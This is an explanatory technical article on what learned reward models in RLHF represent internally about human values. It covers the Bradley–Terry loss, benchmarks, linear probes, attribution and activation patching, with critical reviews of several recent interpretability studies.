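# What learned reward models represent internally about human values

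## What is a reward model, and where could it hold values?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which estimates how much people would prefer that response. Developers train it on human judgements about which of two responses is better, then use it to train a language model, called the policy in this role. The policy writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy so that it writes high-scoring responses more often. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

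Developers build a second network because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves. So developers collect people's comparisons of answers and train the network to fit them, and the rule it learns exists only as the network's weights.

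Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, call reward models "the most direct and explicit encoding of human values in AI systems". That is a strong claim about the inside of a network, and it may or may not be true. (The word "value" is also a trap in this literature. In reinforcement learning a value is an estimate of future reward, while here it means something people care about, such as honesty or kindness.)

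### Preference data

Lambert describes the usual set-up, in which a paid labeller talks with a language model, sees two candidate answers to the latest message and marks which one is better. Labellers can often also mark how much better it is, for example on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and record only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. Meta's Llama 2 team used the strength in training, but dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains shrank with scale. Labellers can also rank more than two answers. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, they ranked between four and nine per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs.

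The "chosen" answer in a pair is the one judged better than the other. A pair can go into the training set even if both answers are wrong or both are right. What the reward model can learn therefore depends heavily on the rejected answers. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a dataset in which every rejected answer is obviously bad. A model trained on such data may learn coarse patterns about refusals or formatting but nothing subtle about truthfulness.

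Language models now make many of the judgements. A developer can show a strong language model the same two answers and ask it to choose, sometimes using a written principle, a method Anthropic introduced as Constitutional AI. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, and one machine preference less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while machine data are biased but not very noisy, so the judging model's bias appears throughout the dataset. He also notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. Outsiders who find something odd inside a reward model can therefore rarely trace it back to the labels.

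### From word prediction to a score

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network holds a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which a stack of layers revises one layer at a time. In an ordinary language model, the last step multiplies the final hidden state by a large matrix, with one row for every token in the vocabulary, to get the odds of each token coming next. Christian and colleagues count about 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 in that of Google's Gemma.

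To make a reward model, developers start from such a network (the base model) and replace the big matrix with a single row of weights. The score is then

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the final hidden state at the last token of the response, $w$ is the new row of weights and $b$ is a constant. The last token is the natural place to take the score from, because each token's hidden state can depend only on itself and the tokens before it. The vector $w$ is the reward direction. The product $w \cdot h$ measures how far the hidden state reaches along it, and any part of $h$ at right angles to $w$ adds nothing.

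The reward direction is a small addition to the base model. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open reward model that researchers often study, has 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, according to *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a paper that presents a software library for looking inside reward models. Its reward direction therefore has 4,096 weights, compared with about 8 billion in the base model. Training on preferences normally adjusts the old weights as well as the new ones, but only lightly, since the common practice, according to Lambert, is a single pass over the data. The network could probably already distinguish most of what it can now distinguish in a text before it was trained on any preference data.

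### The Bradley–Terry loss

What connects the score to the labels is a formula from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons. It turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. The training objective, the Bradley–Terry loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

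$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(\text{score}_{\text{chosen}} - \text{score}_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Take a toy network whose hidden state has three numbers, with $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $b = 0$. Answer A has the hidden state $(1, 0.5, 1)$ and answer B has $(0.5, 0, 0)$. Then

$$\text{score}_A = 2 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, \qquad \text{score}_B = 1 - 0 + 0 = 1,$$

and the model gives A a probability of $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ of being the preferred answer. If the labeller did choose A, the loss is about 0.31. If the labeller chose B, it is about 1.31, and training will push harder.

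Adding 10 to both scores makes them 12 and 11, but the difference is still 1 and the probability is still 0.73. The constant $b$ cancels for the same reason. The loss also stays the same if a different number is added for each prompt, as long as all the answers to that prompt receive the same one. So a score of 12 has no meaning by itself, and nothing in the loss implies that an answer scoring 12 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 3 on another. Doubling both scores, however, widens the gap to 2 and raises the probability to 0.88, because the size of the gap expresses the model's confidence.

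One training step on the toy pair can increase the reward for a property the labeller didn't care about. When A wins, the loss moves $w$ in the direction of $h_A - h_B$, here $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong answer, here 0.27. With a step size of 1, the new reward direction is about $(2.13, -0.87, 0.77)$, and the probability of A rises to 0.80. All three weights went up because A had more of all three quantities. Suppose the first number tracks accuracy and the third tracks length. The labeller may have cared only about accuracy, but the weight on length rose twice as much because the answers differed twice as much in length. Only other pairs, in which the accurate answer is the shorter one, can show which property the labeller preferred. If the dataset has few of those, the network learns a shortcut, a property that goes along with preferred answers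 in the training data without being what people wanted.

*From Approximation to Emergence* correctly describes reward model training as logistic regression on score differences. The formula requires only one number per answer that predicts choices on pairs like those in the dataset, so using it doesn't mean assuming that human values are a single quantity. Lambert describes this as compressing many dimensions into one, and many different sets of considerations can produce the same ranking.

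### RewardBench, and how developers use reward models now

The standard test of a reward model is how often it gives the better answer a higher score in pairs it has not seen. RewardBench (2024) was the first public benchmark to measure this, and guessing scores 50% on it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%, and models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original. The best model in the paper's results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1% overall, with 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

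One of the six parts, called Ties, tests the gaps between scores as well as their order. The request "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven good answers, and a sensible reward model should score all of them above every wrong answer while keeping the gaps among them small. A model that scores "green" far above "red" has learned an unintended preference, which accuracy on pairs alone would not reveal. Malik and colleagues also found that a reward model works well in RLHF when it descends from the same family of base models as the policy, and that a mismatch can greatly reduce performance, so the model at the top of the leaderboard is not necessarily the best choice. The benchmark is even less informative about what a network represents internally, since two models can rank the same pairs correctly for quite different reasons.

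Reward models are now one of several sources of reward. Where a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, developers can let the program decide. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes such rule-based rewards as efficient and harder to game, and gives the Qwen2.5-Math models as a case where developers combined the checker's yes or no with a trained reward model's score. For open-ended tasks, the main alternative is a language model that writes out a verdict. Wu's survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) calls these judges generative reward models and links their growing popularity to better reasoning. A judge may also work through a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports using all of these at once for one language model: rule-based checkers for logic and code, a judge that compares open-ended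 answers with a reference answer, and a rubric for research reports. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the mix is nine parts rubric score to one part rule-based check. Scalar reward models are still in use. Lambert still gives RLHF the central place in the preference stage of training, and on RewardBench 2 the best judge scored 82.1%, just behind the best scalar model. The leading laboratories' reward models are mostly closed, and Nadaf notes that tools which need the weights cannot be used on them. Christian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major company or nonprofit laboratory had openly released a reward model. That is no longer true, since the Allen Institute for AI released several with RewardBench 2, but the ten models Christian and colleagues studied had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and came from smaller developers.

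### Where a value could sit

Someone looking for an open reward model's preference for honest answers, if it has one, would naturally start with the hidden states. There is one for every token at every layer, and each can carry information about the text, such as its language, its tone, whether it refuses the request, and perhaps whether it is true. Nadaf writes the final hidden state as a running sum that starts with a vector for the token itself, to which every layer adds two contributions. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other comes from a block that transforms what is already there. Because the score is linear in the final hidden state, researchers can multiply each contribution by $w$ to find how many points it added, a method they call attribution.

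The reward direction is the second candidate, since its weights determine which differences between final hidden states raise the score and which lower it. But the same 4,096 numbers in $w$ apply to every prompt, whether it asks for a love poem or about drug doses, so the reward direction cannot by itself hold a preference such as "be brief here and thorough there". If a reward model has such a preference, its earlier layers must implement it by moving the final hidden state further along $w$ when a response suits its prompt. Finding the model's values therefore requires examining the hidden states as well as $w$, because by the last layer they may already encode much of the model's evaluation of the response, not only neutral facts about it.

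Some reward models have a third place that could hold values. They have several attribute heads, each a separate linear output for a named quality such as helpfulness or safety, and often a small gating network that weights the heads based on the prompt.

Researchers mostly use three tools to examine these places. One is the probe, a simple classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to predict some property of the text from the hidden states alone. If the probe succeeds on texts it has not seen, the hidden states contain information about that property in a form that a simple rule can extract.

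A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary it has learned. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it.

Activation patching is an intervention in which a researcher runs the reward model on one answer, replaces a component's activations with those from a run on another answer, and measures how much the score changes. Nadaf notes that preference pairs suit this method well because each pair already supplies a better and a worse answer to the same prompt.

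### Encoded, used, valid

These tools support different claims, and much confusion in this area comes from mistaking one claim for another. The weakest claim is that a reward model encodes some information, meaning that one can decode it from the hidden states. A stronger claim is that the model uses the information, so that changing it changes the score. The strongest is that the score is valid, meaning that it tracks what people care about.

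The toy network can encode a feature in its final hidden state without using it in the score. If formal answers differ from casual ones by exactly $(1, 2, 0)$ in that state, a probe could separate the two kinds without error. Yet $w \cdot (1, 2, 0) = 2 - 2 + 0 = 0$, so formality has no effect on the score. This conclusion wouldn't follow at an earlier layer, because later layers can turn one direction into another. A base model also has to track formality, sentiment and much else to predict text, so a successful probe on a reward model may be detecting something that preference training didn't change. Running the same probe on the base model is the natural control.

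Showing that a reward model uses a component requires intervening on it, because attribution can mislead. A component can add a lot along the reward direction and still be dispensable if other parts of the network compensate for its removal. Later components may also depend on one that adds almost nothing directly. In the two open reward models Nadaf examined, the components with the largest attributions were not reliably the ones whose activations mattered most under patching, though the comparison used only one preference pair for each quality tested.

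Looking inside the network cannot settle validity, because the standard lies outside it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions labellers who reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. A reward model that learned from them to score confidence highly would encode confidence, use it and predict the labels well, but it would still poorly serve people who wanted correct answers. It is also unclear whose wishes should set the standard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling comparisons from many people produces one score that reflects who gave the comparisons, how the developers sampled them and which loss they chose, rather than a neutral human preference. Any claim that a reward model is valid should therefore specify for whom.

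Benchmarks such as RewardBench are the usual evidence for validity, and they are decent evidence for the kinds of answers they cover. But their answer keys are partly machine-made. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had two language models judge each answer and kept the verdict when both agreed. Good results also may not carry over to other kinds of answers, because preference data determine the score only for the kinds they contain. A reward model could encode honesty, use it and judge it correctly on short factual questions, but still misjudge it in long medical answers that no labeller ever compared.

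## Which preferences can be decoded from the hidden states?

A probing experiment on a reward model needs a set of responses that people have labelled for one quality, for example as harmful or harmless. The researcher runs each prompt and response through the reward model and saves the hidden state at the last token. The reward model's own weights stay frozen, so nothing the researcher does can add information to it. The saved vectors then become the training data for a linear classifier. With $k$ possible labels and hidden states of $d$ numbers, the classifier is a $d \times k$ matrix $W_c$, and it predicts

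$$P(\text{label}) = \text{softmax}(h W_c),$$

where softmax turns one number per label into probabilities that sum to 1. With two labels, only the difference between the two columns of $W_c$ matters. The probe then amounts to a single direction in the same space as the reward direction, along which harmful and harmless responses come apart.

A two-label probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 8,192 weights. That is enough to fit chance patterns in a few thousand training examples, so the probe should be judged only by its accuracy on responses held out of training. This accuracy should be compared with two baselines. The first is the accuracy of a classifier that always answers "harmless", which is 90% if 90% of the test responses are harmless. The second is the accuracy of the same probe on the base model's hidden states.

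### Six qualities in open reward models

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang et al., 2025; published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026 with Wang as first author) reports the broadest experiment of this kind. It introduces MRMBench, a benchmark built from two existing datasets with graded labels. The labels for harmlessness come from PKU-SafeRLHF, and those for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from HelpSteer. Each probe is trained on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 responses and tested on about 1,000. An easy version of the benchmark merges the grades into two labels per quality, and a hard version merges them into three.

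The full results cover 35 models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, six of them marked as baselines. These are some of the accuracies on the easy version, in per cent:

| Quality | RM-Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (baseline) | GPM-Llama-3.1-8B | URM-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5 | 80.4 | 90.9 | 87.5 |
| Helpfulness | 71.7 | 66.3 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Correctness | 74.5 | 69.4 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
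| Coherence | 72.5 | 67.0 | 69.9 | 72.6 |
| Complexity | 90.9 | 89.1 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 79.1 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Average | 74.4 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 80.6 |

URM-Llama-3.1-8B has the best average. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively but have more difficulty with finer distinctions (URM's average falls to 68.9 on the hard version). They also conclude that no model ranks high on every quality.

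The first of those conclusions looks too generous, because the paper doesn't report the score for always guessing the most common label, and that score is probably high. RM-Gemma-2B and an unrelated 3-billion-parameter model built on OpenLLaMA score within 0.2 points of each other on all six qualities. (UltraRM-13B has the same six numbers in a shifted order, probably because of an error in the table.) Different networks would be unlikely to match this closely unless their probes gave nearly every response the same label. The results on the hard version also fit this explanation, since it leaves the "Helpful" class unchanged and both models again score 71.7 on helpfulness.

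If the first column of the table is the score for a constant guess, then a probe that learned nothing averages 74.4, and most of the apparent success disappears. Excluding UltraRM-13B, whose numbers are shifted, no model in the full results scores above 82.2 on verbosity or 72.7 on coherence, and the best score on complexity is 91.2. On helpfulness and correctness, the best models beat the constant guess by three or four points. The evidence that reward models encode harmlessness is solid, however, with a score of 90.9 against 54.5 for the constant guess. The hard version adds a little evidence for verbosity, where URM reaches 70.1 and several weak models score about 62.

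The other qualities may still be represented in the hidden states despite this result. A probe that classified 66% of the helpful responses and 66% of the unhelpful ones correctly would have found real information, but it would still be less accurate than always guessing the more common label, which scores 72%. Accuracy is a poor measure when one label dominates. A measure that weights the labels equally would show whether these qualities can be decoded.

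The constant-guess problem matters less for fairness and ethics, the two qualities that Huo and colleagues added in an appendix, because their training labels are close to balanced (52% fair, 58% ethical). These qualities also come closest to what most people would call values. Eight reward models score between 76.4 and 82.3 on fairness and between 69.5 and 76.3 on ethics. But GPT-4o, a language model, supplied the labels, so the probes recover GPT-4o's judgements of these qualities. The results also lack a baseline model for comparison.

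### What the base model already encodes

The baselines should show how much reward training adds. According to the paper, GPM-Llama-3.1-8B is a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its harmlessness score is 90.9, compared with 80.4 for the baseline. The baseline already covers about 70% of the distance to 90.9 from 54.5, the suspected score for a constant guess. Reward training seems to have improved a distinction that the network could already mostly make.

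The paper is inconsistent about what the baselines are. The main text describes them as reward models trained on preference data, while the appendix describes them as not trained on preference data. If the main text is right, the comparison is between two reward models and there is no base-model control. Even if the appendix is right, developers usually give "Instruct" models some preference training. The gap is wider for Gemma-2-27B, whose baseline scores 70.2 on harmlessness, against 87.2 for a Skywork reward model of the same family and size. Instruction tuning may account for part of the difference.

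Other work makes it plausible that ordinary language models hold much of this information. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) prompted a frozen language model to judge a response, then trained a probe on its activations to tell good responses from bad ones. Scores from one such probe, on Microsoft's Phi-4, had correlations of 0.21 to 0.76 with reference ratings, depending on the comparison. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen3-1.7B to reproduce rubric judgements on answers to science questions. The probe reached a macro-F1 (which weights rare and common labels equally) of 0.767 with 50 training questions and 0.834 with 1,000. A small nonlinear network did only slightly better, reaching 0.840 at best, so the information was already in a form that a linear rule can use. Averaging the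 hidden states over all tokens scored 0.761, worse than using only the last token's hidden state.

The paper also used one of those probes as a reward model to train a policy. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) built a reward model by using a sparse autoencoder to pick out preference-relevant directions in a language model's representations and putting a small reward head on top. A head that small can do little except combine what the language model already computes. With under 1% of the usual trainable parameters, SparseRM beat most mainstream reward models on three preference tasks.

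Reward models can also inherit leanings from their base models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues compared ten open reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). They found that those built on Llama favoured words related to agency, while those built on Gemma favoured words related to communion. A probe for either quality could therefore succeed on a reward model for reasons unrelated to the preference data.

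### Distance as a measure of reliance

Huo and colleagues also wanted to know which of the six qualities a reward model relies on when it scores a particular response. For each quality they sorted a set of labelled responses into groups and computed a centroid for each group, a kind of average hidden state. They then measured how far the hidden state of a new response lies from each centroid:

$$d = \lVert h - c_i \rVert_2.$$

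They interpret a short distance to the harmlessness centroids as a sign that the response's score depends mainly on harmlessness. In their example, a request for pipe bomb instructions is close to those centroids.

The formula doesn't include the reward direction, so the reading doesn't follow. In the toy network from the previous section, with $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$, two hidden states that differ by $(1, 2, 0)$ are about 2.24 apart but get the same score. Two that differ by $(0.5, 0, 0)$ are 0.5 apart, but their scores differ by 1. Distance shows which labelled examples a response resembles. The pipe-bomb request may resemble the harmlessness examples simply because they come from a dataset full of dangerous requests, while the examples for the other five qualities come from a dataset of more ordinary requests.

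Huo and colleagues also used the distances to filter responses during reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF. They discarded every response that lay more than 140 units from all the centroids. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons against the starting policy, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when the same number of responses was discarded at random. This is decent evidence that, regardless of what a reward model's scores rely on, they are less trustworthy far from familiar examples.

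### Do probe results predict the trained policy?

To test this, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, using five amounts of preference data (from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs) and two Llama base models. They used each reward model to train the same starting policy. For every quality, the correlation between probe accuracy on the hard version and the policy's win rate on that quality was above 0.8. Over all qualities together, the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.34 for RewardBench and 0.78 for RM-Bench, another benchmark of paired answers. GPT-4 did most of the judging, but the correlations stayed strong when people judged three of the qualities on a sample of 200 prompts.

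The ten reward models differ mainly in size and amount of training data. More data probably improves both the probe and the policy. If so, the correlation would appear even if the score didn't depend on what the probe decodes. It's also unclear whether the result would hold across reward models from different developers, which someone choosing a reward model would need to compare.

The probe result for verbosity is the same whether a reward model rewards long-windedness or penalises it, since both require distinguishing verbose answers from succinct ones. The win rate, however, counts the more concise answer as the winner. A high correlation between the probe result and the win rate must therefore depend on these ten models all sharing the same preference about verbosity, which the probe cannot detect.

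### Learned feedback patterns

Earlier work looked for the feedback signal in the policy instead of the reward model. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah et al., 2023; published at NeurIPS in 2024) fine-tuned small language models, with 70 million to about 2 billion parameters, on three tasks and tested whether a probe could recover the feedback from their activations. The first task used PPO to train models to continue film reviews, rewarding positive words according to VADER, a lexicon in which people rated words from −4 to +4. The other two used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. One of these favoured helpful and harmless answers, and the other favoured toxic ones.

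Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers that changed most during fine-tuning, then trained probes on the autoencoders' output. The probes' training data consisted of triples such as "That movie was great", "okay" and "awful". The probes were trained to predict the distance between the activations for the positive or negative word and those for the neutral one, rescaled to the range of the reward. Marks and colleagues then tested whether these predictions agreed with the lexicon's ratings.

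The probes' rankings of words barely matched the lexicon's. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.093 for Pythia-160m, 0.042 for Pythia-70m and 0.023 for GPT-Neo-125m. Only the Pythia-160m result was statistically significant, and it corresponds to putting about 55% of word pairs in the right order. The probes were better at predicting whether a word was positive or negative. Depending on the model, they were right for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. One error was "precious", which the lexicon rates at 2.7 and the GPT-Neo probe rated at −0.81.

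On the two DPO tasks, the probes only had to classify feedback as positive or negative, and they were 99.8% to 100% accurate. But a probe that detected only toxicity would also score near 100% on both tasks. For both, Marks and colleagues had a language model write more and less toxic versions of the same texts, and in the toxicity task they swapped which version counted as positive. The paper defines a learned feedback pattern as the difference that fine-tuning makes to the activations, so the natural check would have been to try the same probe on each model before fine-tuning. For the sentiment task, the paper instead used a regression with random weights as the comparison.

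An intervention provides better evidence. GPT-4 selected the autoencoder features whose descriptions seemed relevant to the sentiment task. Removing these features lowered the average reward from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m, but left it at 1.43 in GPT-Neo-125m. Some of the features evidently affected the text generated by the two Pythia policies.

### Topic or judgement?

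A probe that passes the base-model control could still be detecting something that merely accompanies the labels. For example, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained a reward head on pairs of captions, one written by a person and the other by a model. The head learned to tell human writing from machine writing. On a benchmark where models had written both responses, it tended to score the wrong response higher.

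*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research report on language models' own choices, distinguishes descriptive from evaluative information. A probe that predicts which tasks a model will choose might only detect that a task is a maths problem, which is descriptive, if the model happens to choose maths problems. An evaluative representation would instead encode how favourable the task is to the model in its present context. The two can be impossible to tell apart on ordinary data.

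One partial check is to test a probe on topics left out of its training data. The report's probe, trained on the activations of Gemma-3-27B, predicted the model's preferences on these topics with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.63 for the same probe on pretrained Gemma, before instruction tuning, and 0.35 for one on a small text-embedding model. So topic alone explains some of the signal and post-training adds to it, but a large part is in the pretrained network.

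The more telling test is to change the context so that the preference reverses while the task stays the same. A descriptive probe's scores should then stay the same, while an evaluative probe's should reverse. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, a later paper from the same project. They asked Gemma to choose between pairs of tasks, fitted a utility to each task from those choices (much as the Bradley–Terry loss fits scores to preferences) and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities. They then applied the probe to 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a benign task on the same topic. The probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below benign ones under the model's default assistant persona, and 1.15 points above them when a prompt told the model to play an evil persona.

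A probe on a separate text encoder, given the same conversations, went from −3.23 to −1.01. So the wording of the persona prompt moves a descriptive probe much of the way to zero, but not past it. Gilg and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The chance that the model chose the first task rose from about 1% to about 99% over the range of strengths they tested, while a random direction of the same size had no effect.

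Across a whole set of tasks, the result is less clear than the sign flip suggests. The assistant-trained probe predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of only 0.24, though this is clearly better than the −0.15 from assuming the persona shares the assistant's preferences. In the earlier report, a probe of the same kind failed on a sadistic persona, with a correlation of −0.16. What this direction encodes seems to be partly shared across contexts and partly specific to the one it came from.

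### The same controls on reward models

For reward models, the only base-model control is the ambiguous one that Huo and colleagues reported. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published the reversal test on a reward model, even though it would take little compute.

Researchers could change the context by changing the prompt. For example, they could take a question with one long answer and one short answer, and add either "explain in detail" or "reply in one sentence" to the question. A verbosity probe should rate the long answer as more verbose in both cases. A helpfulness probe should reverse its ranking of the two answers if it tracks helpfulness, but not if it tracks length or detail. The same design would work for values themselves. For instance, a writer could ask for frank criticism in one version of the prompt and encouragement in the other.

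The helpfulness probe can be compared with the reward model's score, which should reverse its ranking of the two answers if the model handles the prompt correctly. If the score reversed but the probe didn't, the probe would be at fault. If neither reversed, the reward model might have no judgement that depends on the prompt in this way. This is plausible because even the best model on RewardBench 2 was weak on precise instructions.

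## Which of that information produces the score?

If a tiny reward model's final hidden state has two numbers and its reward direction is $w = (1, 0)$, the score is the first number. If the second number encodes politeness, a probe can recover politeness perfectly from the hidden state, but politeness adds nothing to the score.

In another network, politeness could lie along the same axis one layer earlier and determine which answer scores higher. Suppose that at that layer a polite answer A has the state $(1, 3)$ and a blunt answer B has $(1, 0)$. The last layer moves the value of the second coordinate into the first, so it adds $(3, -3)$ to A's state and nothing to B's. The final states are $(4, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, and A scores 3 points higher because it is polite.

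Whether a piece of information affects the score depends on what later layers do with it. Researchers can study this by calculating how many points each part of the network contributes, or by changing a part and measuring how the score changes.

### Splitting the score among the layers

Each layer adds two vectors to the hidden state, one from its attention sublayer and one from a second sublayer called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). At the last token, the running total after $L$ layers is

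$$u = e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell),$$

where $e$ is the vector the token starts with, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the additions from attention and the MLP in layer $\ell$.

Llama-type models rescale this total before they compute the score. They divide it by $s$, the root mean square of its entries, and multiply each entry by a learned constant. Those constants can be folded into the reward direction, which gives a slightly different vector $\tilde{w}$. Because a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products,

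$$\text{score} = b + \frac{1}{s}\Big[\tilde{w} \cdot e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (\tilde{w} \cdot a_\ell + \tilde{w} \cdot m_\ell)\Big].$$

This is exact. A network with 32 layers has 64 sublayers, and each gets a definite number of points, positive or negative. The only complication is that $s$ depends on all the additions together. A sublayer that writes a large vector at right angles to $\tilde{w}$ gets no points, but it makes $s$ larger, which shrinks the other sublayers' points.

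Nadaf's software leaves the rescaling out and works with $w \cdot u$, so its contributions are similar to the true ones but don't add up exactly to the score. Its other basic tool, the Reward Lens, takes the running total after layer $\ell$ for each answer in a pair and projects it onto $w$. The difference between the two projections shows how much of the final gap already lies along the reward direction at that layer. In the two-number example, the difference is 0 before the last layer and 3 after it.

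### The depth at which the preference appears

Nadaf applied these tools to two open reward models, both with 32 layers and built on Llama. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 has a single reward direction. ArmoRM has 19 attribute heads, and a gating network sets their weights for each prompt. The study is an unreviewed, single-author preprint. It used about 695 pairs from RewardBench for each model, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness and 95 for verbosity. For each pair, Nadaf recorded the layer at which the gap first reached half its final size, as a fraction of the network's depth. The table gives the average and standard deviation of this fraction, and the average size of the final gap in each model's own units.

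| Quality | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final gap | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, half the gap appears only at about layer 29 of 32, a depth of 0.90. Nadaf considers this consistent with a single mechanism that assembles the preference near the output. But the polite and blunt answers in the two-number example would show the same late jump, even though the network already represents them differently a layer earlier. The lens detects only what lies along the final reward direction, and earlier layers may encode the same preference along other directions. The logit lens, on which Nadaf's tool is modelled, has the same problem in language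 models. Some researchers get around it by training a translation for each layer, but Nadaf projected every layer straight onto $w$. So 0.90 is the depth at which the preference moves onto the reward direction, and the preference could have formed much earlier.

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) reports activation patching in a 16-layer preference-tuned language model, where the effect of patching peaked at a middle layer. This is only weak evidence about reward models, because the study used a small dataset and tested a policy instead of a reward model.

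Nadaf attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths to its many heads. That may be right, but noise would also produce them. If the final gap for a pair is close to zero, half of it is closer still, and a small random fluctuation in an early layer can cross that threshold. ArmoRM's depths increase in exactly the same order as its final gaps, from correctness through verbosity and helpfulness to safety, which is what noise predicts. (Four points are not many, and Skywork's depths show no such order.)

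It's also unclear what the ArmoRM numbers measure. Nadaf averaged the 19 heads' directions to get the model's reward direction, giving every head the same weight on every prompt. ArmoRM's actual weights change with the prompt, so a gap may appear at one layer along the averaged direction and at a different layer in the score.

### Why attribution and patching can disagree

According to attribution, the last few MLPs contribute most of the score. Nadaf ranked the components for each pair. In both models, the last MLP was among the top ten for at least 192 of the 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. In Skywork, the second-to-last MLP was in the top ten for at least 195. ArmoRM's contributions were more spread out. For safety, its second most frequent top-ten component was the MLP in the thirteenth layer, which appeared for 139 of the 200 pairs.

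Attribution measures which parts of the model add points to the score directly, and these can differ from the parts that cause those points. In the two-number example, attribution assigns all 3 points of the gap to the last layer, but that layer only moves information that an earlier layer put there. Replacing the earlier layer's output for A with its output for B would remove the whole gap, even though attribution assigns that layer no points.

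The opposite can also happen. Suppose one sublayer adds 3 points and a later one tops the total up to 3 whenever it falls short. Attribution credits the first sublayer with 3 points and the second with none. Yet replacing the first sublayer's output doesn't change the score, because the second adds back whatever is missing.

To find out how often the two measures disagree, Nadaf ran activation patching on three pairs of answers, one each for helpfulness, safety and correctness. Nadaf copied activations from the rejected answer into the preferred one, one sublayer at a time, then ranked the 64 sublayers by patching effect and by attribution. Nadaf compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

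| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points), but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP had the largest effect (30.31 points), followed by the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention sublayer (6.09). On the correctness pair, attention sublayers in the middle of the network ranked highest. Nadaf's explanation is that redundant parallel paths compensate for a missing late MLP, while nothing can make up for a damaged early layer.

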